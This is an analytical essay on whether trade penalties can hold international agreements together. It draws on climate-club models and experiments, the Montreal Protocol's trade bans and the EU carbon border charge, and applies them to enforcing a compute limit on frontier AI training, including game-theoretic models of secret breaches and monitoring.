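In *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, Casari and Tavoni (2024) studied unequal players. They put 315 students in Bologna into groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 12 points and either kept all of them or contributed all of them. A contribution gave everyone in the group 8 points if it came from the large player, 6 if it came from the medium player, and 4 if it came from the small player. If all three contributed, each earned 18 points, but any player could earn more by keeping the 12 while the others contributed.

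In the club version, players could choose a treaty option that committed them to contribute and to punish any non-contributor, provided at least one other player chose it too. A punisher lost 1 point per target. Each punishment took 8 points from a small player, 5 from a medium one and 2 from a large one, much as a trade penalty would hurt a small economy most. The targets could strike back on the same terms.

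The club raised the share of contributions from 43.5 percent to 56.5 percent, though the statistical evidence for the increase was fairly weak. Net earnings fell from 14.76 points a round to 13.74, because players spent more on punishment and retaliation than they gained from the extra contributions. About 60 percent of non-contributors chose to retaliate if anyone punished them. Small players lost the most, averaging 12.8 points with a club and 15.3 without one, while large players earned slightly more with a club.

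In theory, everyone could contribute and nobody would have to punish. But two players could start a club, and they then had to punish the third if it refused to contribute. Treaty choices took effect 427 times, and in 206 of those cases the player had to punish somebody. Barrett and Dannenberg's multilateral groups could not link until they had enough committed members to make joining worthwhile for the rest.

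Casari and Tavoni describe their experiment as a stress test because punishment was costly for those who imposed it. They also point out that it is only one experiment. Still, the losses came from incomplete clubs, which fits the theoretical concern about stopping short of full membership.

### A penalty that members would impose

A trade penalty can hold a treaty together only if an outsider loses more from the penalty than it gains by free-riding, and if countries have a way to reach the tipping point together. Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. A country that doubts this will expect to free-ride without being penalized.

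Barrett and Dannenberg assume that members impose the tariffs, but their own figures show why members might hesitate. Suppose four of the five countries have joined and trade is worth 3 per partner. Each member gets 17 during a trade war with the fifth country, but would get 20 if the four let it free-ride. The trade war makes sense for them if it soon persuades the fifth country to join, since everyone would then get 22. If the fifth country can hold out, the members will be tempted to drop the tariffs.

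Eichner and Pethig found the same problem with a complete trade ban. They modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel or in the damage they suffer from climate change. All countries but one have joined a treaty, and the members threaten to stop trading with the last country unless it joins too. In some cases the last country would have joined anyway, and in others the ban failed to bring it in or even drove it away. Where the ban would have held an otherwise unstable treaty together, one group of members always lost by imposing it. Payments from other members could make up for this loss in some of these cases but not all.

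A modest tariff is more credible because the countries that charge it may benefit from better terms of trade, at least until the outsider retaliates. But the outsider may lose less from a modest tariff than it gains by free-riding. Barrett argues in the 2008 article that punishments generally become less credible as they become more severe. If countries regard the treaty as unfair, a severe penalty may also seem illegitimate to them and start a trade war.

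Governments that fear facing the penalty one day may ask for easier obligations, so that the treaty keeps its members but achieves less. Linking the treaty to trade may also damage trade agreements. *Trade policy, cross-border externalities and lobbies*, a theoretical study of self-enforcing agreements, finds that when governments value trade and environmental policy independently of each other, linking the two strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Stricter environmental standards might then come with higher tariffs.

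Barrett adds that the penalty must apply to members that break the treaty as well as to countries that stay out. Otherwise a country could join to avoid the penalty and then ignore its obligations.

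## How large a penalty do the climate models call for, and where do they fail?

Economists have used models of the world economy to estimate how large a trade penalty must be to outweigh the gain from free-riding on carbon emissions cuts, which game theory alone can't determine. Their estimates range from a tariff of about 2 percent to one of 50 percent. In some of the models, penalties break up a treaty that would otherwise have survived.

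### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would each keep their carbon price at or above an agreed level. Members would also charge a uniform penalty tariff, meaning one percentage rate on all imports from countries outside the club.

Nordhaus tested the club on a model of 15 regions, among them the United States, the European Union, China and India. Each region weighs the cost of cutting its emissions against the climate damage it avoids and the effect of tariffs on its income. The model covers a single period and uses data for 2011. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne with every whole-number tariff from 0 to 10 percent, 44 combinations in all. In each case he set the carbon price equal to the damage a tonne does to the whole world. A computer then searched for a club that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

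In one of his examples, the United States is deciding whether to join when all the other high-income countries are members and the carbon price is $25. Joining would raise its annual spending on cutting emissions from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion and spare it $3.4 billion a year of climate damage. Without a tariff, it would therefore be $8.2 billion a year better off outside.

A 4 percent tariff reverses this. The United States would lose $15.6 billion a year from tariffs on its exports if it stayed outside the club, and would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the countries still outside if it joined. Joining is now better by $44.1 billion. Most of that comes from taxing other countries' exports, a gain that would disappear if everybody joined. Even without that gain, the $15.6 billion penalty for staying out is larger than the $8.2 billion saving.

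A lower tariff could be enough. If every other region belonged to the club and the tariff were 2 percent, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year. The United States would also emit about 800 million tonnes more than it would as a member, which would do $16 billion of damage to other countries. The penalties and the damage are of the same order of magnitude across all 15 regions too, with penalties totaling $102 billion and damage to others totaling $124 billion.

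The table gives the participation that Nordhaus reports for particular tariffs.

| Carbon price | Emissions cut if all 15 regions join | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Most or all regions at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | 9 regions at 1%, all from 2 or 3% |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 regions at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 regions at 9%, not all even at 10% |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the search from a club of the countries with binding Kyoto Protocol targets, and without a tariff that club collapsed in every run.

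The club does badly at a carbon price of $100 because the penalty stays the same while the cost of membership grows. In the model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so going from $25 to $100 makes the cut four times as deep and sixteen times as expensive. The damage the United States avoids at home also grows sixteenfold, so its saving from staying out would rise from $8.2 billion a year to about $131 billion. A 4 percent tariff would still cost it only $15.6 billion. At mid-range tariffs, so many regions refused the $100 price that the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target.

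Likewise, a penalty the size of Nordhaus's would not be enough to enforce a compute limit if countries had to give up far more to obey it than they would under a $25 carbon price.

Regions also differ in how readily they join in response to a tariff. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff above zero, the European Union joined in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Countries that trade little or emit a lot of carbon per dollar of output are the hardest to bring in.

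### Why tax all imports?

Most earlier proposals would have used carbon duties, which tax each import according to the carbon that its producer emitted in making it. Nordhaus found that few countries would join in response to such duties, although they look fairer than a flat tariff. This is because a country harms others through all its emissions, while a carbon duty covers only those that went into its exports. For example, American coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty would hardly affect them.

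In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) estimated the most that carbon border taxes could cut emissions. Their model has 18 industries and divides the world into 13 large countries, the European Union and five groups of neighbouring countries. They began with each country charging the carbon tax that suits it best, then added the best possible border taxes. World emissions fell by a further 1.3 percent, only 3.4 percent of the further reduction that a carbon tax at the globally best rate would have achieved.

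They give three reasons. The duty depends on the average emissions of a whole national industry, so a factory that cleans up its production pays the same duty as before. Many emissions come from goods and services that nobody exports. When the duties reduce demand for fuel, its price falls, which encourages countries without a carbon tax to burn more.

A carbon duty is also small compared with the value of most goods. In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) puts typical emissions at about 0.3 kilograms per dollar of output. A duty of $110 a tonne would therefore add about 3 cents to each dollar of imports. Bourany calculates that the club would have to charge $1,250 a tonne to match the effect of a 50 percent tariff.

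Carbon tariffs may be more useful as a threat. Hagen and Schneider describe a 2016 model by Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford in which a group of countries with a carbon price can impose carbon tariffs on the rest. Each outsider can join, retaliate or do nothing. In the model, the threat improved prospects for cooperation even though outsiders could retaliate. But the model did not cover whether members would want to stay, which matters most for a treaty.

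A levy on chips, like a carbon duty, would fall on a narrow range of goods. Carbon duties are weak because most emissions don't come from making the imports they tax. A chip levy would reach much more of the activity that the agreement limits, because a country without its own advanced chips has to import them, or rent computing time abroad, for any large training run. But it would still leave the country's other trade alone, and Nordhaus's tariff gets its force from taxing that trade.

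### A penalty that pays those who impose it

Most sanctions hurt both sides. Nordhaus points out that European sanctions on Russian energy companies would probably raise energy prices in Europe. A low tariff can be an exception, because the country imposing it gains from better terms of trade.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a club imports $100 billion of goods a year from an outsider and taxes them at 2 percent. The outsider's exporters lower their prices by 1 percent to keep their customers. The club's governments collect about $2 billion, while its buyers pay about 1 percent more, or $1 billion, so the club gains about $1 billion. It loses a little of this because some buyers give up purchases that were worth making. As the tax rate rises, that loss grows faster than the gain, so the club's net gain peaks at some rate and falls to zero at twice that rate.

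In Nordhaus's model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2 percent tariff on every other region if it were the only member. This figure assumes that governments have amended trade law to forbid retaliation, as Nordhaus proposes.

A large seller can make a similar gain by taxing its exports, which is closer to what a chip levy would do. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour derive that, leaving climate aside, the best export tax for a country with a small share of the foreign market is 1 divided by the trade elasticity, a measure of how readily buyers switch to other countries' goods when the price rises. They estimate an elasticity of 3.98 for electronics and machinery, which implies a tax of about 25 percent. For chemicals, where buyers switch more easily, the elasticity is 8.6 and the tax is about 12 percent. The best rate also rises with the seller's market share. Electronics and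 machinery is a very broad category, and buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives than buyers of most machines, so the best rate for chips could be considerably higher.

### Later models with higher penalties

To get past the limits of his single-period model, Nordhaus (2021) followed clubs over many periods in *Dynamic climate clubs*. He reports being surprised by how much clubs and rapid technological change depend on each other, since neither was enough alone. This fits the trouble at $100 in the earlier model. Better technology makes compliance cheaper, so a given penalty can support a deeper cut.

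Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club has stronger penalties than Nordhaus's. Members set the import tariffs and export taxes that gain them the most at outsiders' expense. In the model these typically total about 17 percent, before any adjustment for carbon, compared with the 2 to 5 percent tariffs that produced most of the effect in Nordhaus's model. Outsiders can retaliate with trade taxes of their own. A core group moves first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would join.

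The club's effect depends heavily on which countries start it. If the European Union and the United States do, every country joins at a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, and world emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China starts it with them, the price can rise to $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent, which is 68 percent of the reduction under the best worldwide carbon tax. If the European Union starts it alone, the club achieves only 33 percent of the reduction under that tax.

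These results are encouraging, but they assume that the core countries have already committed. The model doesn't explain why the United States or China would commit first. This is the central difficulty for a compute limit, because both detailed proposals begin with an agreement between those two countries.

In Bourany's model, if countries are free to leave and none retaliates, the best agreement for the world has a carbon price of $110 a tonne and a tariff of 50 percent. Russia, some other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran stay out. If countries could not leave, the best price would be $130 and every country would belong.

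No tariff, however high, could bring in the remaining countries. Tariffs can cost a country at most its gains from trade, and a carbon tax can cost more than that for a fairly closed economy that sells oil and gas. The club could attract these producers by lowering the carbon price far enough, but the weaker cuts everywhere else would outweigh the benefit of their membership.

Bourany then tried a tariff on oil and gas. This targeted the income that had made producers resist joining, and every country joined the club, even with a higher carbon price. A tariff on a well-chosen product can therefore bring in countries that a general tariff can't. The parallel with chips is imperfect, since the fuel tariff taxes what outsiders sell and a chip levy would tax what they buy. In both cases, though, the penalty depends on how badly the outsider needs the trade.

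### When outsiders retaliate

Hagen and Schneider tested Nordhaus's club with the same 15 regions, carbon prices and tariffs, but they used a full model of world trade and allowed retaliation. In their model, a group charges a carbon price equal to the total damage that a tonne of emissions does to its members, so the price rises as the group grows. For each of the 32,767 possible groups, they checked whether any member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and whether any outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

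The table shows the lowest tariff at which a treaty of all 15 regions was stable, and how far emissions fell compared with when countries acted alone.

| Damage per tonne | Tariff needed, no retaliation | Tariff needed, with retaliation | Emissions cut by the stable group without tariffs | Emissions cut if all join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| $25 | 2% | 3% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
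| $50 | 5% | 6% | 0.6% | 18.0% |
| $100 | 10% | More than 10% | 1.0% | 25.8% |

Retaliation raises the necessary tariff only slightly. It mainly affects whether countries can reach full membership at all. In every case with retaliation, a world with no treaty was also stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne and a 2 percent tariff, a country that started the club alone would lose between roughly $10 billion a year (the United States) and $30 billion (China). In Nordhaus's model, the United States would gain $23 billion from the same move.

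Tariffs could also make a partly formed club lose members. Without tariffs, a group with 58 percent of world output was stable at damage of $12.50 a tonne, and one with 32 percent was stable at $50. If such a group introduced tariffs and outsiders retaliated, it would break up in most cases. It could grow towards full membership only at $12.50, or at $25 with a tariff above 7 percent. At every level of damage, a group needed well over half of world output before tariffs helped, which agrees with the tipping point in the simpler theory.

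In the summary of their published article, Hagen and Schneider add that a club can use trade sanctions successfully only if both Europe and the United States are members, and that sanctions can damage trade substantially even when they enlarge the club. Nordhaus thought this damage trivial, estimating it at $0.4 billion a year against gains of $34 billion, with a $25 carbon price and a 1 percent tariff. However, countries outside the club never retaliate in his model.

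In Bourany's model, countries had more reason to leave a club with a high carbon price and moderate tariffs when outsiders could retaliate together. But a large enough club could threaten a trade war so costly that every country joined.

The United States may be an exception. In a 2017 paper that Hagen and Schneider cite, Böhringer and Rutherford concluded that other countries could not use tariffs to force it back into the Paris Agreement. Even a trade war was not a credible threat, they found, because the United States has too much power over world prices. A compute limit that depended on American membership could not count on a general tariff to secure that membership.

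### Why the models disagree

Retaliation explains much of the difference between Nordhaus's results and those of Hagen and Schneider, but not all of it, because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also allow retaliation and still find that every country joins. In their model, a core group of countries commits first, so the others know the club already exists when they decide. Hagen and Schneider have no such core. They let every region leave, and a world without a treaty remains a possible result. Whether a few large powers would commit before anyone else is a political question, and the answer is an assumption in each model.

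The carbon price that members must adopt also matters. Nordhaus gets full membership with low tariffs at $25 a tonne, while Bourany is trying to support $110. When Nordhaus varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, participation at $50 and $100 changed considerably. When he varied the tariff rate that would be best for a country by a factor of six, the results barely changed. For his club, then, knowing the cost of membership is much more important than knowing exactly how much a tariff earns.

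Eichner and Pethig get more pessimistic results partly because they study a complete embargo, which members often had no interest in carrying out. A tariff brings members revenue and better terms of trade, but an embargo stops the trade that produces these gains, so members bear the cost of the penalty without them. How well the embargo worked also depended on how much the countries differed.

Sesmero and Evans (2022) reviewed this work in *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox* and found little research on how trade sanctions combine with other incentives when countries deal with each other repeatedly. Studies that do cover repeated dealings leave out the trade network through which a sanction would act.

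Nordhaus also assumes that each extra tonne of carbon does the same damage as the last. He briefly considers a threshold beyond which damage would be unlimited, but leaves it out of his model. If there were such a threshold, many different combinations of countries could keep the world below it, and a club might survive one country leaving but not several joining and leaving at once. Advocates of a compute limit fear something closer to such a threshold than to steadily rising damage.

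## What happened when real treaties restricted trade with outsiders?

Few environmental treaties have restricted trade with outsiders, so there is little history to test the models against. The most successful of these treaties, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, is also the closest precedent for a chip levy, because it restricted trade in the chemicals it was meant to limit. Manufacturers bought those chemicals as inputs, much as AI developers buy chips.

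### What the ozone treaty required

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and industry used them in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and to clean electronics. Because CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, each country could keep using them and leave it to others to stop.

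Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It originally required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production and consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten extra years to comply.

Cutting CFC production looked expensive at the time. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and installed equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on them. Even so, the treaty's members tightened the schedule at later meetings, requiring rich countries to end almost all production of the main CFCs by the end of 1995.

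### What the trade article banned

The table shows how the treaty restricted trade with outsiders in the CFCs and halons it covered from the start.

| Traded item | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The chemicals, bought from outsiders | Ban | January 1990 |
| The chemicals, sold to outsiders | Ban | January 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators and aerosols, bought from outsiders | Ban | By May 1993 |
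| Products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | Members considered a ban and dropped it | 1993 |
| Technology for making or using them | Members discouraged exports and gave no new subsidies | From the start |

The export ban originally applied only to developing-country members, under the 1987 text reproduced in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*. Rich members could sell to outsiders, but from 1993 those sales would count against their own limits.

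The treaty defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country with a consumption limit of 10,000 tonnes made 10,000 and exported 2,000. It would count as consuming 8,000, so it could import 2,000 to replace what it had sold. But if the buyer was outside the treaty, the exporter could not subtract the sale, so it could not import a replacement. Each tonne sold to an outsider left the exporter's own industry with one tonne less. The rule worked rather like a levy, since it discouraged such sales without banning them. Amendments later extended the export ban to all members.

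A meeting of the members could exempt from the restrictions an outsider that obeyed the limits and reported its data. In the amended text published by UNEP, a member that had not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical also counted as an outsider for trade in that chemical.

The bans were also meant to stop companies from moving CFC production to a country outside the treaty and selling the output back to members. The OECD found very few documented cases of this.

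### How membership grew

The Protocol's minimum participation clause, set out in UNEP's *Article 16*, required ratification by at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs, so the treaty could hardly have started without the United States. The treaty met both requirements in time to take effect on the earliest possible date, 1 January 1989.

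The first import ban came a year later. Hagen and Schneider found that sanctions imposed by a small club can drive its members away, but the treaty avoided this danger because its members already made up most of the world market by then.

Developing countries were slower to join. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, when members meeting in London agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries. By September 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people in total, and none made or used a significant amount of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

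### Did the trade bans bring countries in?

Commentators most often point to South Korea. Its factories supplied 36 percent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient and ignored a ban on buying the chemicals. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. If members of the Montreal Protocol had banned products made with CFCs, Korea could have lost much of that trade. Korea joined the treaty on 27 February 1992, according to UNEP.

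Members never imposed that ban. In 1993 a panel of experts reported that CFCs used to clean electronics left no detectable trace in the finished product. Tests might find traces in other goods, but would cost far more than they were worth. If the threat did influence Korea, it did so before anyone had established whether members could carry it out. A similar threat against AI services trained on untaxed chips might face the same detection problem, but a levy on the chips themselves would not.

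Korea had other reasons to join, including technical help, possible funding and public concern about the ozone layer. The claim that trade was decisive rests on outside observers' accounts and the size of the exports at stake, which are weaker evidence than a statement by the Korean government would be.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to study a more general effect, the influence of existing members on other countries' decisions to join. In Wagner's model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and membership becomes more attractive over time. Existing members can speed up the treaty's growth by making membership more valuable to others, or slow it by making free-riding more attractive. Wagner estimated the direction and strength of this effect, then ran simulations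 to explore what might produce it.

Barrett and Dannenberg report that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol led other countries to ratify, as the theory predicts, and they credit the trade restriction. But during the same years substitutes became cheaper and the fund began paying out, which could also have led many countries to join at around the same time. I expect any estimate based on ratification dates to have trouble separating these influences completely.

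Among the later amendments, 116 countries had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 by 1997, but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The London trade ban covered widely used chemicals, such as the solvent methyl chloroform, while the Copenhagen ban covered a group of chemicals with no identified uses. This rough comparison fits the idea that trade bans attracted members, but countries also had two fewer years to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment.

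### Cheap substitutes

Another explanation is that giving up CFCs was easy. DuPont, the main American producer, said in October 1986 that alternatives could be available in volume within five years if companies had enough incentive to develop them. Some alternatives were better than expected. Switching to other aerosol propellants saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year, and Texas Instruments cut its annual cleaning costs by more than $300,000 after redesigning how it made electronics.

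A country doesn't need to fear a penalty if complying saves it money. Substitutes for CFCs probably explain much of why members could tighten the limits so quickly. They explain early membership less well, because industry was still arguing in 1987 that no affordable alternatives existed. The treaty also helped to create the substitutes. The OECD thought the trade bans strengthened the signal to companies that CFCs had a limited future.

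Customers may also have pressured exporters independently of the treaty. Chinese refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect, while Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports. This helped persuade China to bring its phase-out forward by five years.

### American self-interest

The United States had good reason to limit CFCs whatever other countries did. It banned them as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. One study estimated that the treaty as amended in 1992 would prevent 6,494 skin cancer cases per million Americans in 2100, compared with a current incidence of about 2,000. That estimate is for action by all members, but the United States used a third of the world's CFCs and could have secured part of the benefit alone.

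This explains why the treaty had a committed core before the trade bans began, but not why countries such as Korea followed. It also means that the Montreal Protocol was never a test of whether a trade penalty could create that core, which is the difficulty climate clubs face in the models.

### Money for poorer countries

India and China had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, and their growing use of refrigerators could have cancelled out cuts in CFC use elsewhere. They also had large home markets and could have made their own CFCs, so the trade bans gave them little reason to join. Both said clearly that they would join only if rich countries provided enough financial help.

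The resulting fund was to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Its initial budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, and members added $80 million to cover India and China. They then agreed to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. Some countries quickly acquired more capacity to make the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation from the fund.

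The fund is a serious reason to doubt that trade bans achieved near-universal membership by themselves. According to the OECD, the fund brought in India and China, whose membership then made the trade bans strong enough to bring in nearly everyone else. In *Multilateral environmental agreements, trade and development*, Neumayer says the two effects are almost impossible to separate for developing countries. He accepts that trade measures were important in deterring outsiders from free-riding, but attributes members' good compliance mostly to the fund.

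A chip levy might likewise do more to keep smaller importers in an agreement than to persuade China, which has its own chip industry, to join one.

### Members that missed their targets

The Protocol was much more lenient toward members that failed to comply than toward countries that stayed out. Russia, Latvia and Lithuania reported difficulties complying, and in 1997 the other members recommended that international funding bodies consider helping them. Neumayer argues that countries usually break environmental treaties because they lack money or administrative capacity, so trade penalties would not address the cause. That reasoning would apply poorly to a compute limit if governments broke the limit deliberately to get ahead.

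Members did adopt some trade controls against breaches. One barred a country that was still making a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. But members rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with any member that failed to introduce the required import and export licences. The Protocol therefore provides little evidence about whether trade penalties can stop members from cheating.

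Smuggling was a larger problem. Rich countries had nearly stopped producing CFCs, but people there still needed them for old refrigerators and air conditioners, and developing countries could legally keep making them. Traders passed off new CFCs as recycled ones or sold shipments in countries they were only supposed to pass through. The illegal trade reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. A chip levy would create a similar incentive to smuggle.

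### A wildlife treaty that was harder to enforce

CITES, the 1973 treaty on international trade in endangered species, also has rules for trade with outsiders. A member may accept wildlife products from an outsider if they come with documents comparable to the treaty's own permits, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for negotiators of a plastics treaty.

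Nearly every country has joined CITES, but it has not stopped substantial poaching and trafficking. Wildlife trade is harder to control than CFCs, which only a few factories made, because millions of people can catch or sell wild animals and plants. Many developing countries also lacked the staff and money to run the permit system, and CITES gave them little financial help. Neumayer finds much the same weakness in the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Both treaties' trade rules relied on border controls that many members could not operate properly.

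In this respect advanced chips are more like CFCs than like wildlife, at least until they leave the factory.

### Europe's carbon border charge

No climate treaty has restricted trade with outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg note that an early draft of the Paris Agreement included several options for dealing with such restrictions, but the final agreement was not linked to trade. The European Union has acted alone through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, whose payment phase began in January 2026.

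The charge covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at a price based on the EU's own emissions permits. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A government that taxes carbon at home can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to Europe, even if it never joins a climate club.

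Several trading partners have moved toward carbon pricing. Brazil passed a law creating a carbon market in December 2024. China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, the same year Turkey passed a climate law providing for a carbon market. India has also been setting up a carbon trading scheme. Governments made most of these decisions after they knew the paying phase was coming but before it began.

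The connection is clearest for Turkey, which sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU and published a plan in 2021 for adapting to European climate rules. It is weaker for China, which had planned to include heavy industry in its carbon market before the EU proposed the border charge. Timing alone can't show how much the charge changed these governments' policies.

It is also too early to judge the full effect. Importers owe the charge on goods brought in during 2026, but the certificates do not go on sale until February 2027. The EU reduces the charge to match the free permits that its own producers still receive, and will apply it in full only from 2034.

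Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. India and China have objected to it, and in August 2025 the United States got Europe to promise to work on more flexible rules. So far, the charge has led to more bargaining and legal argument than open trade war, perhaps partly because it is small and covers few goods, like the carbon duties in the models.

### What the successful treaties shared

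Besides the Montreal Protocol, Barrett and Dannenberg point to MARPOL, an international agreement to limit oil pollution from ships, which spread a new technical standard for tankers. Coastal states had their own reason to keep non-complying tankers out of their ports, and these tankers became less useful as more ports excluded them.

Members of both treaties could impose the restrictions without giving up much. A coastal state protected its own waters by turning away a polluting ship, and countries phasing out CFCs lost little by refusing to buy them from outsiders. Both treaties also took effect only once enough countries had joined. The restrictions applied in places governments could monitor, such as ports and a limited number of factories.

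Outsiders also had an acceptable way to comply. Shipowners could use tankers that met the standard. Countries that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, and often received money to help them switch. A country that gave up frontier training would have no comparable substitute for the models it could no longer build, unless other members gave it access to theirs.

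## What does a state or a company gain by breaking a compute limit?

A country that breaks a climate treaty saves the cost of cutting its emissions, and the saving hardly depends on how many other countries comply. In the earlier examples with simple payoffs, a country gained 3 by free-riding, whether none or all of the others contributed. A country that broke a compute limit could also gain a military or economic lead if its models became more capable than its rivals', and the lead would be larger if those rivals were complying.

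### A gain that grows as others comply

Adding one term to the five-country linkage game shows how this affects a trade penalty. In that game, members trade freely with each other and have trade wars with outsiders. Suppose that an outsider also gains an amount g for each country that restrains itself. The term g is invented for illustration, and Barrett and Dannenberg's model has nothing like it.

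If free trade is worth 3 per partner and all five countries belong, each gets 22. A country that left would get 13 plus 4g, because the other four would still be restraining themselves, so all five stay only if g is below 2.25. If free trade is worth 1 per partner, each member gets 14 and a country that left would still get 13 plus 4g, so all five stay only if g is below 0.25.

The table shows the first case, with trade worth 3.

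| Other members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Stays out, g = 0 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Stays out, g = 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Stays out, g = 2 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Stays out, g = 3 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

Without g, staying out becomes less attractive as membership grows. A g of 1 exactly cancels this effect. When g is 2, a country prefers to join only once all four others have joined, so a minimum participation clause would have to require four signatures instead of three. When g is 3, a country does better outside however many others join, even with linkage.

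Making the agreement larger does not solve the problem. With F again the gain from free-riding and G the value of free trade with one partner, a country stays in a full agreement of N countries if

g < G − F/(N − 1).

With many countries, the last term almost disappears, because a free-rider loses its trade with many partners at once. The gain g does not shrink in the same way, because each additional member is also another rival to get ahead of.

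The size of g would differ between countries. A country with no frontier developers could not get ahead of anyone by breaking the limit, so its g would be close to zero and a trade penalty could work on it much as in the climate models. For the United States and China, g would come mostly from getting ahead of each other, and it might be larger than any loss of trade.

A country has more to gain from breaking the limit secretly than from withdrawing openly, because it keeps its free trade until the others find out. If trade is worth 3 per partner, the country would get 25 plus 4g until then, compared with 22 for complying.

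### The temptation to advance in secret

Gan quantifies this temptation in a model of two countries, a leader and a follower, that have agreed to pause frontier development. Each can keep to the pause or advance in secret. The table shows what a country gets, before it pays for any monitoring.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
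| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs combine the chance of catastrophe with what a country gets if it survives. In the model, survival is worth 1 to a country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

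If both countries pause, each has a 90 percent chance of keeping benefits worth 3 (survival and half of the control). The expected value is 2.7, or 2.5 after subtracting the burden of pausing. A country that advances alone has an 80 percent chance of keeping benefits worth 5 (survival and all of the control). Its expected value is 4, or 3.2 after subtracting the burden of development.

Advancing rather than pausing gains a country 0.7 if the other country pauses and 0.4 if the other country advances too. Each country therefore does better by advancing whatever the other does, although both prefer a mutual pause to a race. As in the illustration with g, a breach is worth most when the rival complies.

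Monitoring can remove the incentive to break the limit. If the other country discovers the secret advance in time, it resumes development and both end up with a payoff of 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a breach, because a 32 percent chance of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2 average about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

That requirement is surprisingly low, but meeting it only makes cheating unprofitable on average. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Better monitoring would lower that rate, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives roughly a 49 percent chance of catching a cheat at the start of the pause.

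### Why the response window shrinks

The chance of discovery depends partly on the response window, which is the time the other parties have to answer a breach before it gives the violator a decisive lead. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up even if the leader stopped. It takes this long because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing what the leader has already worked out, and less of that remains as the gap closes.

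Both countries keep adding computing capacity during the pause. Gan assumes that capacity doubles every six months, which matches the fourfold yearly growth in hardware production that Plan A would allow. A secret project that starts later has more compute available, so it catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
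|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

As the window for finding a breach shrinks, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the same 32 percent chance of finding one. After 18.9 months, when the window falls below 6.89 months, the agreement gives each country less than the payoff of 1.0 it would get without one. The countries could still deter a breach at month 24, but doing so would cost them more than they gain by cooperating.

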